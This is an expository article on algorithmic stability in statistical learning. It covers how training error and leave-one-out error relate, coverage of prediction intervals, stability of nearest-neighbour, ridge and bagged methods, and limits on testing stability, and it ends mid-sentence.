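# Algorithmic stability, leave-one-out error and the coverage of prediction intervals

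## Training error, leave-one-out error and prediction intervals

Two common methods use the available data to estimate how large a predictive model's errors will be on new cases. The first averages the model's errors on its own training data, which takes no extra work but usually gives too low an estimate. The second, leave-one-out cross-validation, removes one data point, refits the model to the rest, records the error on the removed point, and repeats this for every point. Its estimate is nearly unbiased, meaning that its average over many datasets would be close to the right answer. But it requires fitting the model once for each data point, which is rarely practical for a large neural network.

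A learning algorithm is stable if removing one training point barely changes its predictions. When an algorithm is stable enough, its training error and leave-one-out error are close. The idea goes back to the 1970s. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, bounded the error of the leave-one-out estimate for classifiers that depend only on the few nearest data points, and Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, sharpened the bound. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, extended the approach from classification to regression and analyzed training error as well as the leave-one-out estimate. Statisticians have since applied the approach to prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a new outcome with a stated probability.

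Anyone who wants to use these results needs to know when training error can replace leave-one-out error on average. It also matters whether anything follows about individual points, for example that a model's training error is higher at the points where its prediction varies most from one training set to another.

### The set-up and the three risks

The training data consist of n examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Each example $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ pairs an input $x_i$ (a patient's age and symptoms, say) with a label $y_i$ (the change in blood pressure after treatment). A learning algorithm maps any such set of examples to a model f, and f(x) is the model's prediction at input x. A loss $\ell(f, z)$ scores the prediction at one example. The usual choice for numerical labels is squared loss, $(y - f(x))^2$, and for classification the loss can be 1 for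 a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

The theory also assumes that the algorithm is symmetric, meaning that shuffling the training examples leaves the model unchanged. Bousquet and Elisseeff also consider only deterministic algorithms. This appears to exclude neural networks, because stochastic gradient descent processes examples in a random order and a different order gives a different network. To include them, the assumption can be weakened to symmetry in distribution. Bian and Barber (2022) point out in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that gradient descent meets this weaker condition if it draws its examples uniformly at random.

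Write $f_{-i}$ for the model that the same algorithm produces from the other n − 1 examples when example i is missing. Three quantities then need names. The true risk is the expected loss of f on a new example z from the same distribution:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(f, z)].$$

The training risk is the average loss of f on the examples that produced it:

$$R_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, z_i).$$

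The leave-one-out risk is the average loss at each training example of the model fitted without it:

$$R_{\text{loo}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_{-i}, z_i).$$

Nobody can compute the true risk, because it depends on the unknown distribution. The training risk and the leave-one-out risk need only the data.

A small example shows how training error and leave-one-out error differ. The data are the four numbers 0, 3, 6 and 15, with no inputs, and the algorithm predicts the next number by the mean of the ones it has. The mean of all four is 6. A number's training residual is the error at that number under the model fitted to all four, and its leave-one-out residual is the error under the model fitted without it.

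| Number | Mean of all four | Training residual | Mean of the other three | Leave-one-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −6 | 8 | −8 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 7 | −4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Under squared loss the training risk is (36 + 9 + 0 + 81)/4 = 31.5, and the leave-one-out risk is (64 + 16 + 0 + 144)/4 = 56. Each leave-one-out residual is 4/3 of the corresponding training residual. For the mean of n numbers this factor is n/(n − 1), so with a thousand numbers the two risks would differ by about 0.2 per cent.

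We can also compare both estimates with the true risk of the mean. If the numbers come from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the true risk of the mean of n of them is on average $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. The training risk averages $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)$, and the leave-one-out risk averages $\sigma^2(1 + 1/(n-1))$. With n = 4, the true risk averages $1.25\sigma^2$, so the training risk is far too low on average, at $0.75\sigma^2$, and the leave-one-out risk is slightly too high, at about $1.33\sigma^2$.

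### Why training risk is usually too low

Fitting moves a model towards the observed labels, so its error on those labels is usually lower than its error on new ones. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, called this shortfall the optimism of the training error and showed that its expected size depends on how much each label affects its own prediction. For example, if the mean of four numbers is used to predict each of them, each number has a weight of one quarter in its own prediction.

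Efron's example was a kicker in professional American football. A two-parameter model used distance to predict whether each of 100 field-goal attempts would succeed, and it got 31 wrong. Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.310 was too low by only 0.012, because with 100 attempts and two parameters, each attempt has little influence on the fit. When the same model was fitted to a random 20 of the attempts, the estimated shortfall rose to 0.066.

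At the other extreme, the training risk carries no information about the true risk. Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, describe a rule for data in which every label is 1 and the inputs are random points between 0 and 1. The rule predicts 1 at inputs in the training set and 0 everywhere else. Its training risk is 0 and its true risk is 1, for any n. Its leave-one-out risk is also 1, because each removed input is no longer in the training set. A less contrived case is the single-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new point the label of the closest training point. Every training point is its own closest point, so, as Devroye and Wagner noted, with continuous inputs the training error is zero however bad the classifier is. They also proved that the training error becomes a reasonable estimate if the classifier takes a vote among many neighbours,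 since each point's own label then has little effect on its prediction.

The general formula comes from a swap. Let $f^{(i)}$ be the model that results from replacing example i with a fresh draw. Then $z_i$ is a new example for $f^{(i)}$, and a new example is all that true risk requires, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R - R_{\text{train}}] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f^{(i)}, z_i) - \ell(f, z_i)].$$

The right-hand side is the average rise in loss at a point when another point replaces it in the training set. By symmetry, the choice of i does not matter. The rise is positive for most algorithms, but it need not be. A rule that ignores the data and always returns the same function has zero rise and therefore no bias, and the rise would be negative for a rule built to do worse on its training points than elsewhere.

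### Why leave-one-out risk is nearly unbiased

The model $f_{-i}$ does not depend on example i, so for that model $z_i$ is as good as a new example. The expected loss of $f_{-i}$ at $z_i$ is therefore exactly the expected true risk of a model trained on n − 1 points. This holds for every i, and the average of n terms with the same expectation has that expectation too, even though the terms are far from independent. Hence

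$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{loo}}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{true risk of a model trained on } n-1 \text{ points}].$$

Leave-one-out error is an exactly unbiased estimate of the expected risk of a model trained on $n-1$ points. It is called "nearly unbiased" only because the model of interest is trained on $n$ points, and one more point usually helps a little. The leave-one-out figure for the mean of four numbers was therefore $1.33\sigma^2$, the exact expected risk for a mean of three.

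A single leave-one-out estimate can be badly off even if such estimates are right on average. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) gives a simulated example of a fourth-degree polynomial fitted to 20 points. The training risk was 1.99, and the true risk, averaged over the same 20 inputs, was 2.40. The leave-one-out risk was 3.59, further from the true risk than the training risk was, and one of the 20 points accounted for 40 per cent of it.

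A subtler problem is that cross-validation does not track the error of the particular model that was fitted. The same article reports a simulation of 100 datasets of 200 patients each, in which a logistic regression was fitted to each dataset and cross-validated by leaving out ten patients at a time. The cross-validated error averaged 1.16, reasonably close to the average true error of 1.07. But across the 100 datasets, the cross-validated error tended to go down as the true error went up. It was estimating the average error over all possible training sets, and was no guide to which of the 100 fitted models were worse. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) starts from the same observation, but argues that repeated cross-validation can still improve the estimate of one specific model's performance when combined with a held-out test set.

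The expected gap between the leave-one-out estimate and the true risk of f is the average change in loss at a new point when the training set gains one example. For training ris, the expected gap is the average change in loss at a training point when another point replaces it. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that both biases measure sensitivity to a single example. If an algorithm has little of that sensitivity, both biases are small, and the usual reason for preferring leave-one-out risk to training risk mostly disappears.

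### Prediction intervals and three readings of coverage

A prediction interval is a range C(x), computed from the training data and the new input x, that should contain the new label with a chosen probability 1 − α, such as 90 per cent. It is meant to indicate how far off an individual patient's forecast might be, which an average loss does not.

An obvious way to build a prediction interval is to take the prediction plus or minus a quantile of the absolute training residuals. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, call this the naive interval and explain that it usually contains the label less often than intended, because overfitting makes training residuals smaller than errors on new points. The jackknife interval uses leave-one-out residuals instead. With four data points and a target of 80 per cent, the quantile under their convention is the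 largest of the four residuals, so predicting the mean of 0, 3, 6 and 15 gives a naive interval of 6 ± 9 and a jackknife interval of 6 ± 12.

Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the label. This probability depends on what we treat as random, and there are three sensible choices here.

The weakest reading averages over everything, training set and test point alike:

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

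Without a qualifier, "coverage" means marginal coverage, the long-run proportion of prediction intervals that contain the true response when the procedure is repeated with new training data each time.

An analyst has one training set and will use it for many predictions. Training-conditional coverage holds that set fixed and averages over test points only. It can differ greatly from marginal coverage, which also averages over training sets. In Bian and Barber's worst case for a 90 per cent target, one training set in ten yields intervals that never contain the label and the other nine yield intervals that always do, so the average is 90 per cent. Some methods rule this out, such as fitting the model on one part of the data and taking the residuals from a separate held-out part. Coverage for the data in hand then clusters around the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*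 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) derives the exact distribution of this coverage when the residuals have no ties. With 99 held-out points and a 90 per cent target, the distribution has a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

The third reading holds the input fixed and asks for

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

at essentially every x, still averaging over training sets. This is what the patient wants. In the example that Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use, a doctor's intervals are right for 95 per cent of all patients and could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided the older patients make up the difference.

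No useful method can guarantee coverage at every input for every distribution, unless the inputs take only separate values that recur in the data. Suppose a method had this guarantee. For any input x and label y, we can alter the data distribution so that, with some tiny probability, an example is exactly (x, y). Under the altered distribution the label at x is always y, so the method's interval at x must include y with probability at least 1 − α. But a training set of n examples will almost never contain (x, y), so the method gets practically the same data under the original distribution and must include y there too. Since y could be any label, the interval at x must contain each possible label with probability at least 1 − α, so its expected length is infinite.

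Even a weaker requirement can force the intervals to be very wide. Suppose the doctor wants 95 per cent coverage only within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. Giving everybody a 99.5 per cent interval would achieve this, but those intervals would be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method does essentially better. The doctor can do better by naming a limited family of groups in advance. With a handful of distinct groups and enough data in each, one can compute a separate quantile of the residuals for every group.

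The naive and jackknife intervals each have the same width at every input, so they tend to cover too seldom where labels are noisier than average and too often where labels are less noisy. The overall coverage can still be exactly right. Because a correct average is compatible with very different patterns of error across points, identifying which points have the larger errors requires an assumption about the points themselves.

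## What makes a learning algorithm stable

Training risk and leave-one-out risk are both biased because the loss changes when one example enters or leaves the training set. A definition of stability limits that change. Some definitions limit it for every possible training set and others only on average, but the point at which the loss is measured matters more. It can be a new point, which neither f nor $f_{-i}$ has trained on, or the removed point, which only f has trained on. Overfitting shows up at the removed point, so an algorithm can be perfectly stable at new points and as unstable as possible at removed ones.

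### Four limits on the change in loss

Bousquet and Elisseeff define four kinds of stability. An algorithm has hypothesis stability β if, for every i,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f, z) - \ell(f_{-i}, z)| \le \beta,$$

where the expectation runs over the training set and a new example z. It has pointwise hypothesis stability β if the same holds at the removed example:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f, z_i) - \ell(f_{-i}, z_i)| \le \beta.$$

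Error stability compares only the true risks of the two models, but for every training set and every i:

$$|R(f) - R(f_{-i})| \le \beta.$$

Uniform stability is the strictest. For every training set and every i,

$$\sup_z |\ell(f, z) - \ell(f_{-i}, z)| \le \beta.$$

The bound β normally depends on n, and Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when β falls in proportion to 1/n.

Uniform stability implies the other three because it limits the change in loss at every point, including the removed one. Hypothesis stability does not imply error stability as Bousquet and Elisseeff define them, although they say it does. Hypothesis stability limits only an average over training sets, so the true risk can still change a lot for a rare training set, whereas error stability limits that change for every training set. Hypothesis stability implies only an averaged version of error stability.

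Hypothesis stability does not imply pointwise hypothesis stability. A counterexample is the earlier rule that predicts 1 at training inputs and 0 everywhere else, applied to data where every label is 1. Removing an example changes the prediction only at that example's input, and a new point has probability 0 of landing there, so the rule has hypothesis stability 0. But the loss at the removed point rises from 0 to 1, the largest possible change, so the rule does not have pointwise hypothesis stability.

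Kutin and Niyogi's *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2002) describes a less extreme rule of this kind. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and labels are 1 or −1. The rule copies the label of the nearest training point if it is within a tiny distance d, and otherwise predicts 1. If the inputs are spread evenly, changing one training example alters the predictions on a stretch of length at most 4d, so the true error and the expected loss at a new point hardly change. The training error is zero, but if d shrinks faster than 1/n, the true error approaches the share of inputs whose label is −1, which could be a half. Neither error stability nor hypothesis stability is therefore enough to keep training error near true error.

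### Removing a point and replacing it

Some authors replace a training point with a fresh draw instead of removing it, which keeps the training set at n points. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so by the triangle inequality, an algorithm with uniform stability β under removal changes its loss by at most 2β under replacement. Stability under replacement does not imply stability under removal. For example, a rule that predicts 0 when it has an even number of training examples and 1 when it has an odd number gives the same prediction after any replacement but a different one after any removal.

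The two steps of this argument need different bounds when the loss is measured at the removed point $z_i$. Pointwise hypothesis stability bounds the change in that loss when $z_i is dropped. Adding the fresh example changes the loss at $z_i$ again, but $z_i$ is in neither training set at this step, so hypothesis stability bounds the second change. The correct bound is therefore the sum of the two constants. Bousquet and Elisseeff used twice the pointwise constant, which can fail, as a contrived rule shows. Let the rule predict 1 at training inputs and 0 elsewhere when the number of examples is even, and 1 everywhere when it is odd. If all labels are 1 and n is even, removing a point leaves the loss there at 0, so the pointwise constant is 0, but replacing the point raises the loss there from 0 to 1.

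In *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005) redefined pointwise hypothesis stability in terms of replacing a training point, to correct a mistake that Poggio and colleagues had pointed out in the earlier version. The new definition applies directly to the bias of the training risk, because that bias is the expected change in the loss at a training point when that point is replaced.

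### Changes in prediction

A prediction interval needs the prediction itself to hold steady, so Barber and colleagues state their conditions without a loss. An algorithm has (ε, ν) out-of-sample stability if

$$\mathbb{P}\{|f(X_{n+1}) - f_{-i}(X_{n+1})| \le \varepsilon\} \ge 1 - \nu,$$

and (ε, ν) in-sample stability if

$$\mathbb{P}\{|f(X_i) - f_{-i}(X_i)| \le \varepsilon\} \ge 1 - \nu.$$

Here ε is the largest tolerated change, and ν is the probability of a larger change. Both probabilities average over training sets drawn from one distribution, so the same algorithm can be stable for one distribution and unstable for another.

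Stable predictions imply stable losses when the loss never exceeds M and changes by at most L for each unit of change in the prediction. In that case, (ε, ν) out-of-sample stability implies hypothesis stability Lε + Mν, and in-sample stability implies the pointwise version in the same way. The converse can fail, because different predictions can have the same loss. For example, a prediction that moves from one unit above the label to one unit below it changes by two units, but its squared loss stays the same.

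| Kind of stability | What is limited | Where | For which training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | loss | a new point | on average |
| Pointwise hypothesis | loss | the removed point | on average |
| Error | true risk | average over new points | every one |
| Uniform | loss | every point | every one |
| Out-of-sample | prediction | a new point | with probability 1 − ν |
| In-sample | prediction | the removed point | with probability 1 − ν |

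In-sample and out-of-sample stability coincide for a model as simple as the mean of four numbers. The mean predicts the same value everywhere, so dropping the 15 from 0, 3, 6 and 15 moves every prediction from 6 to 3, both at new points and at the removed one. The two kinds of stability differ when a model can fit a single training point closely without changing its predictions much elsewhere.

### Nearest neighbours

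The k-nearest-neighbour method predicts at x by averaging the labels of the k training points closest to x. Removing point i changes the prediction at a new point only if i was among the k neighbours. All n training points are equally likely to be among them, so the probability is k/n. The method therefore has out-of-sample stability with ε = 0 and ν = k/n, whatever the distribution of the data. With k = 5 and n = 1,000, removing a given training point leaves the prediction at a new point unchanged at least 99.5 per cent of the time.

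At the removed point this argument gives nothing, as Barber and colleagues note, because every training point is its own nearest neighbour. When point i goes, the next closest point j takes its place, and the prediction at $X_i$ changes by

$$f(X_i) - f_{-i}(X_i) = \frac{Y_i - Y_j}{k}.$$

With k = 1, the full nearest-neighbor model predicts $Y_i$ exactly at training point i, while the model trained without i predicts the label of the closest other point. If labels are noisy, these two predictions differ at practically every training point, even though removing a single point rarely changes the prediction at a new point.

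A larger k reduces the change. If all labels lie between 0 and B, removing a training point moves the prediction at that point by at most B/k, so an average over many neighbours is in-sample stable. This bound depends only on B and k, so more data does not improve it while k stays fixed. B/k is also the largest possible change at any point for any training set, so the worst case does not shrink with n either.

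In classification by majority vote, removing a neighbour changes the prediction only if it changes the majority. Elisseeff and colleagues give a short proof for k = 1. Removing a training point can affect predictions only in its cell, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training point. The n cells cover the whole space and their probabilities sum to 1, so by symmetry each has an expected probability of 1/n, which is the hypothesis stability. For general k the same reasoning gives k/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff also quote a bound from Devroye and Wagner, $(4/n)\sqrt{k/2\pi}$, which grows more slowly with k because one vote among many is seldom decisive. At k = 25 this bound is about 8/n, compared with 25/n from the simpler argument.

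### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is stable at new points and removed points alike. It fits a linear model by minimising

$$F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - w \cdot x_j)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

where the penalty λ discourages large weights. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that methods of this kind have uniform stability of order 1/(λn). Their proof covers a wider class of models and losses, but the linear case has all the main steps. Suppose that no input is longer than κ, and that the loss changes by at most σ for each unit of change in the prediction.

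1. Let $F_{-i}$ be F without the term for example i, keeping the factor 1/n so that the penalty has the same weight. Let w minimise F and let v minimise $F_{-i}$.
2. The average loss is convex and the penalty curves upwards at a known rate, so moving away from a minimum has a definite cost: $F(v) - F(w) \ge \lambda\|v - w\|^2$, and likewise $F_{-i}(w) - F_{-i}(v) \ge \lambda\|v - w\|^2$.
3. Add the two inequalities. Every term that F and $F_{-i}$ share cancels, which leaves only the loss at the removed example: $2\lambda\|v - w\|^2 \le \frac{1}{n}[\ell(v, z_i) - \ell(w, z_i)]$.
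4. The right-hand side is at most $\frac{\sigma}{n}|v \cdot x_i - w \cdot x_i|$, which is at most $\frac{\sigma\kappa}{n}\|v - w\|$. Dividing by $\|v - w\|$ gives $\|v - w\| \le \sigma\kappa/(2\lambda n)$.
5. At any input x the two predictions therefore differ by at most $\sigma\kappa^2/(2\lambda n)$, and the two losses by at most

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}.$$

The last step holds at any input, including the removed one. The penalty limits how far a single example can move the weights.

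Squared loss gets steeper as the error grows, so σ depends on how large the errors can be. For labels between 0 and B, Bousquet and Elisseeff take σ = 2B, which gives $\beta \le 2\kappa^2B^2/(\lambda n)$. With κ = B = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, that is 0.02. But σ = 2B is right only if the predictions also stay between 0 and B, which ridge regression doesn't guarantee. In general, $\|w\| \le B/\sqrt{\lambda}$, because otherwise w = 0 would have a lower F. This allows σ to be as large as $2B(1 + \kappa/\sqrt{\lambda})$, which raises the bound in the example to about 0.35. The bound still falls as 1/n for a fixed λ, but it grows faster than 1/λ as λ shrinks, and with no penalty it becomes infinite.

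### Sparse methods and yes-or-no losses

Sparse methods, such as the lasso, set most weights to exactly zero so that the model uses few features. Barber and colleagues report a proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that such methods are incompatible with in-sample stability. Sparse methods therefore can't guarantee uniform stability either, since it also covers the removed point.

Choosing a single feature can make a learning algorithm unstable. Suppose that two features are identical in every training example except example i, where the first is 0, the second is 1 and the label is 1. A rule that may use only one feature will choose the second and predict example i correctly. Without example i the features are tied, and if the rule then chooses the first, its prediction for example i drops from 1 to 0, however large n is. Ridge regression would spread the weight over both features, so its prediction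 would change only slightly.

This is a worst case, which uniform stability has to cover, but a sparse rule can be very stable on a given distribution. Kutin and Niyogi consider rules that pick the classifier with the lowest training error from a finite list. A rule that chooses one feature from a fixed set might work this way. If one classifier on the list has a strictly lower true risk than the others, the probability that changing one example alters the choice falls exponentially with n.

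The loss causes a similar difficulty in classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, uniform stability can only be 0 or 1. A value of 0 means that removing an example never changes any prediction. Since any training set can be turned into any other by exchanging examples one at a time, such an algorithm must return the same classifier whatever the data. Any algorithm that learns from the data therefore has uniform stability 1, and that value places no restriction on the algorithm.

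Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid the problem by using the real-valued score whose sign is the predicted label. They replace the yes-or-no loss with one that is 1 when the sign is wrong and falls linearly to 0 as the score moves from zero to a chosen margin γ on the correct side. If removing a training point never changes the score by more than β, this loss has uniform stability β/γ.

Kutin and Niyogi keep the yes-or-no loss and allow exceptions. They first require the loss to be steady at every point, but only for most training sets. This is still too strict for a rule as simple as a cut-off on a line between the −1 labels and the 1 labels. If the cut-off depends on the average of the inputs, any change in the data shifts it a little, and points between the old and new positions switch class. So they instead compare the loss at a single point when it is in the training set with the loss there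 when another point has replaced it. They call this cross-validation stability. It is a version of pointwise hypothesis stability in which a point is replaced rather than removed, and it limits the average gap between training risk and true risk.

### Training with random seeds

To cover neural networks and other methods with randomness in their training, Elisseeff and colleagues treated the algorithm as a function of the data and a random seed r, which fixes choices such as the initial weights. Random hypothesis stability β means

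$$\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f_r, z) - \ell(f_{-i,r}, z)| \le \beta,$$

where the expectation now runs over the seed as well. The pointwise version changes in the same way. For uniform stability they first average each model's loss over seeds and then compare the averages, so changes in opposite directions under different seeds can cancel. Their bounds based on uniform stability therefore also need a limit on how much each random ingredient can affect the loss.

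Both models in the definition use the same seed. Elisseeff and colleagues argue that a new seed for each refit would add changes unrelated to the missing example. If two networks trained on identical data differ by half a unit at some input because of their initial weights, a comparison with independent seeds will show about that much instability even for an example that has no influence. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, also hold the seed fixed and treat independent seeds as an alternative definition. Anyone who measures a network's stability has to say which comparison they made, because the results can be very different.

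### Testing for stability

Proofs like the one for ridge regression depend on knowing how the algorithm works. Many modern algorithms are too complicated for such proofs, so one might try to check their stability by experiment. Kim and Barber studied what such experiments can establish. Their black-box test can run the algorithm on any real or simulated data and examine the predictions, but it cannot use the code. They also require the test to be valid without assumptions, meaning that for any algorithm and any distribution that are not (ε, ν) out-of-sample stable, the test wrongly certifies stability with probability at most α.

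They give a simple test that meets this requirement. The test splits the N available examples into separate training sets of size n. It trains the algorithm on each set with and without the last example, compares the two predictions at a fresh point, and counts how often they differ by more than ε. It declares the algorithm stable if a count that low would have probability at most α under a binomial distribution with failure probability ν. The test needs a lot of data. Certifying ν = 0.1 with α = 0.05 takes at least 29 training sets, even if the predictions never differ by more than ε, because $0.9^{28}$ is still slightly above 0.05. For a model trained on 1,000 examples, that means about 29,000 examples.

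No cleverer test does much better. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, state Kim and Barber's result as follows: if an algorithm is stable, the probability that a valid black-box test certifies it is at most

$$\alpha\,(1 - \nu)^{-N/n}.$$

With N = n, ν = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this is 5.6 per cent, barely more than the probability of certifying an unstable algorithm. It rises to only 14 per cent with ten times as much data as the model trains on.

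A test can miss an algorithm's instability when only a rare trigger causes it. A stable algorithm can be altered so that it behaves erratically whenever a peculiar label, say 17.30418, appears in its training data. The distribution can then be altered so that a training set of size n contains this label with probability just over ν, which makes the altered algorithm unstable on the altered distribution. But with probability of about $(1 - \nu)^{N/n}$, the label is absent from all N available examples, and a test that never tries the label itself then gets the same results as it would from the original algorithm. Since the test may certify the altered algorithm with probability at most α, it can seldom certify the original one.

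If there are only a few possible labels and inputs, a test could try them all. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, therefore asked what happens with finite data spaces and a limited computing budget. Their budget $B_{\text{train}}$ is the total number of examples that the test may feed to the algorithm over all training runs. If the algorithm's true probability of a change above ε is ν*, the chance of certifying it is at most

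$$\alpha\left(\frac{1 - \nu^*}{1 - \nu}\right)^{B_{\text{train}}/n}.$$

However much data is available, a test limited to ten full-size training runs will certify even a perfectly stable algorithm at most 14 per cent of the time, for the same ν and α. Luo and Barber conclude that, with limited data, exhaustive search is essentially the only universally valid way to certify stability.

These results still allow tests that make assumptions. An analyst who assumes there are no hidden triggers can refit a model on resampled data and get a reasonable estimate of its stability, though the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption. Both papers concern out-of-sample stability. Uniform stability is even harder to test because it depends on every conceivable dataset, which, as Kim and Barber remark, makes it unsuitable as a target for statistical inference.

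### Producing stability by bagging

Stability is hard to verify, but one can try to design a method to be stable. Bagging, which Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, draws many random samples ("bags") from the n training examples, fits a model to each bag and averages the predictions. Elisseeff and colleagues showed that for bags of m examples drawn without repetition, the stability constant of the average is at most about m/n times the underlying method's constant on m examples. This bound is of little use unless the underlying method is already fairly stable.

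Soloff and colleagues proved a guarantee that needs no stability to begin with. Suppose that all predictions lie between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that a given example is in a given bag. For bags of m examples without repetition, p = m/n. If the average runs over all possible bags, then for every training set and every test point x, the share of training points whose removal moves the prediction at x by more than ε is at most ν, provided that

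$$\nu\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4(n-1)} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For a symmetric algorithm and data from one distribution, this implies (ε, ν) out-of-sample stability. If each bag holds half the data and ν stays fixed, ε falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With n = 1,000 and ν = 0.1, ε is 0.05, a twentieth of the range of the predictions.

The proof rests on a simple fact about averages. The bagged model without point i is the average over those bags that happen not to contain i. So the removal of i matters only to the extent that the prediction from a random bag is correlated with the absence of i from that bag. One prediction cannot correlate strongly with the absence of many different points at once, because those absences are almost independent of each other and a number between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most one half. Let K be the number of points whose removal moves the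 prediction by more than ε. Adding up their effects and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, apart from a small correction,

$$K\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2(1-p)}\sqrt{K\,p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K \le \frac{p}{4(1-p)\varepsilon^2}.$$

With half the data in each bag, only about 100 points can move a given prediction by more than 0.05, whether the training set has a thousand points or a million. Soloff and colleagues also constructed a method whose bagged version is nearly this unstable, so the rate cannot improve by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

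In practice, bagging averages over a finite number of bags, which adds random error. By their formula, about 3,000 bags are enough in this example to guarantee stability with ε and ν both doubled, to 0.1 and 0.2. That is more model fits than the 1,000 needed to leave each point out in turn, though each fit uses only half the data. The restriction to bounded predictions is easier to meet, by clipping every prediction to the range of the training labels and measuring ε as a fraction of that range. Removing a point changes the range only if that point has the smallest or largest label, so this adds at most 2/n to ν.

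Soloff and colleagues tested bagging in simulations with 500 training points and 10,000 bags. Logistic regression on 200 features and deep regression trees were both highly unstable on their own, and bagging stabilised them. A small neural network with one hidden layer exceeded the theoretical limit only slightly without bagging, and bagging made it more stable too.

None of this extends to predictions at the removed point. The guarantee limits how many of the n removals matter at a fixed test point x. In-sample stability measures the effect of each removal at the removed point itself, where it is likely to be largest. Soloff and colleagues show the difference with the memorising rule, which predicts 1 only at its training inputs. After bagging, removing a training point lowers the prediction there from p, the share of bags that contained it, to 0. Every removal has this effect at the removed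 point, but at most one does at any fixed x.

Removing a training point changes a bagged prediction by at most p, the proportion of bags that contain that point. Keeping the in-sample change small for every method therefore requires bags that are a small fraction of the data, which reduces accuracy. Breiman's original version draws n examples with replacement, so each point appears in about 63 per cent of the bags. If all labels are 1, bagging the memorising rule with this version gives training residuals of about 0.37 and leave-one-out residuals of 1.

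## How stability ties training risk to leave-one-out risk

Pointwise hypothesis stability limits how much the loss at a training point changes when that point leaves the training set. Training risk and leave-one-out risk differ by the average of exactly these changes, so it takes one line to prove that stability keeps them close:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{loo}}| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f, z_i) - \ell(f_{-i}, z_i)| \le \beta.$$

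The first step uses the triangle inequality and the second uses the definition. Under uniform stability, every term in the sum is at most β for every training set, so the two risks never differ by more than β.

### Sign and single points

The same average change in loss can come from very different changes at individual points. When the mean of 0, 3, 6 and 15 is recomputed without each number in turn, the squared loss at that number rises by 28, 7, 0 and 63. The average rise is 24.5, the gap between the leave-one-out risk of 56 and the training risk of 31.5, and the number 15 accounts for almost two thirds of it. Similarly, an average change of 0.01 could come from a loss that changes by 0.01 at every point, or by 1 at one point in a hundred and not at all at the rest. Uniform stability caps the change at each point, but the cap is the same everywhere, and the changes below it can follow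 any pattern.

Because of the absolute value, the bound doesn't show which of the two risks is larger. For an algorithm that minimises its total training loss, the training loss at each point $z_i$ is at most the leave-one-out loss (Rakhlin and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round). This is because f has a total loss no higher than that of $f_{-i}$ on all n points, while $f_{-i}$ has a total loss no higher than that of f on the n − 1 points without $z_i$, so the loss of f at $z_i$ can't exceed that of $f_{-i}$. The argument also covers ridge regression if the penalty has the same weight in both fits. For all these algorithms, no changes in loss cancel in the sum, so the expected gap is exactly the smallest valid constant for pointwise hypothesis stability.

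### From leave-one-out risk to true risk

Two estimates can be close to each other and both be wrong. In 1979 Devroye and Wagner dealt with this by bounding the error of the leave-one-out risk and then carrying the bound over to the training risk. For losses between 0 and M, Bousquet and Elisseeff restate their inequality as

$$\mathbb{E}[(R - R_{\text{train}})^2] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}[(R - R_{\text{loo}})^2] + 2M\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f, z_i) - \ell(f_{-i}, z_i)|.$$

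The proof splits $R - R_{\text{train}}$ into $(R - R_{\text{loo}}) + (R_{\text{loo}} - R_{\text{train}})$ and uses $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$. Both estimates lie between 0 and M, so the square of their difference is at most M times its absolute value, to which the one-line bound applies. The resulting inequality relates averages over the whole training set, so it is not enough on its own to support a claim about a single point.

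Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded both errors directly. Their Lemma 7 contains the two bias formulas given earlier, in which each bias is an average change in loss. But an estimate with no bias can still swing widely from one training set to the next. Lemma 9 therefore bounds the mean squared error:

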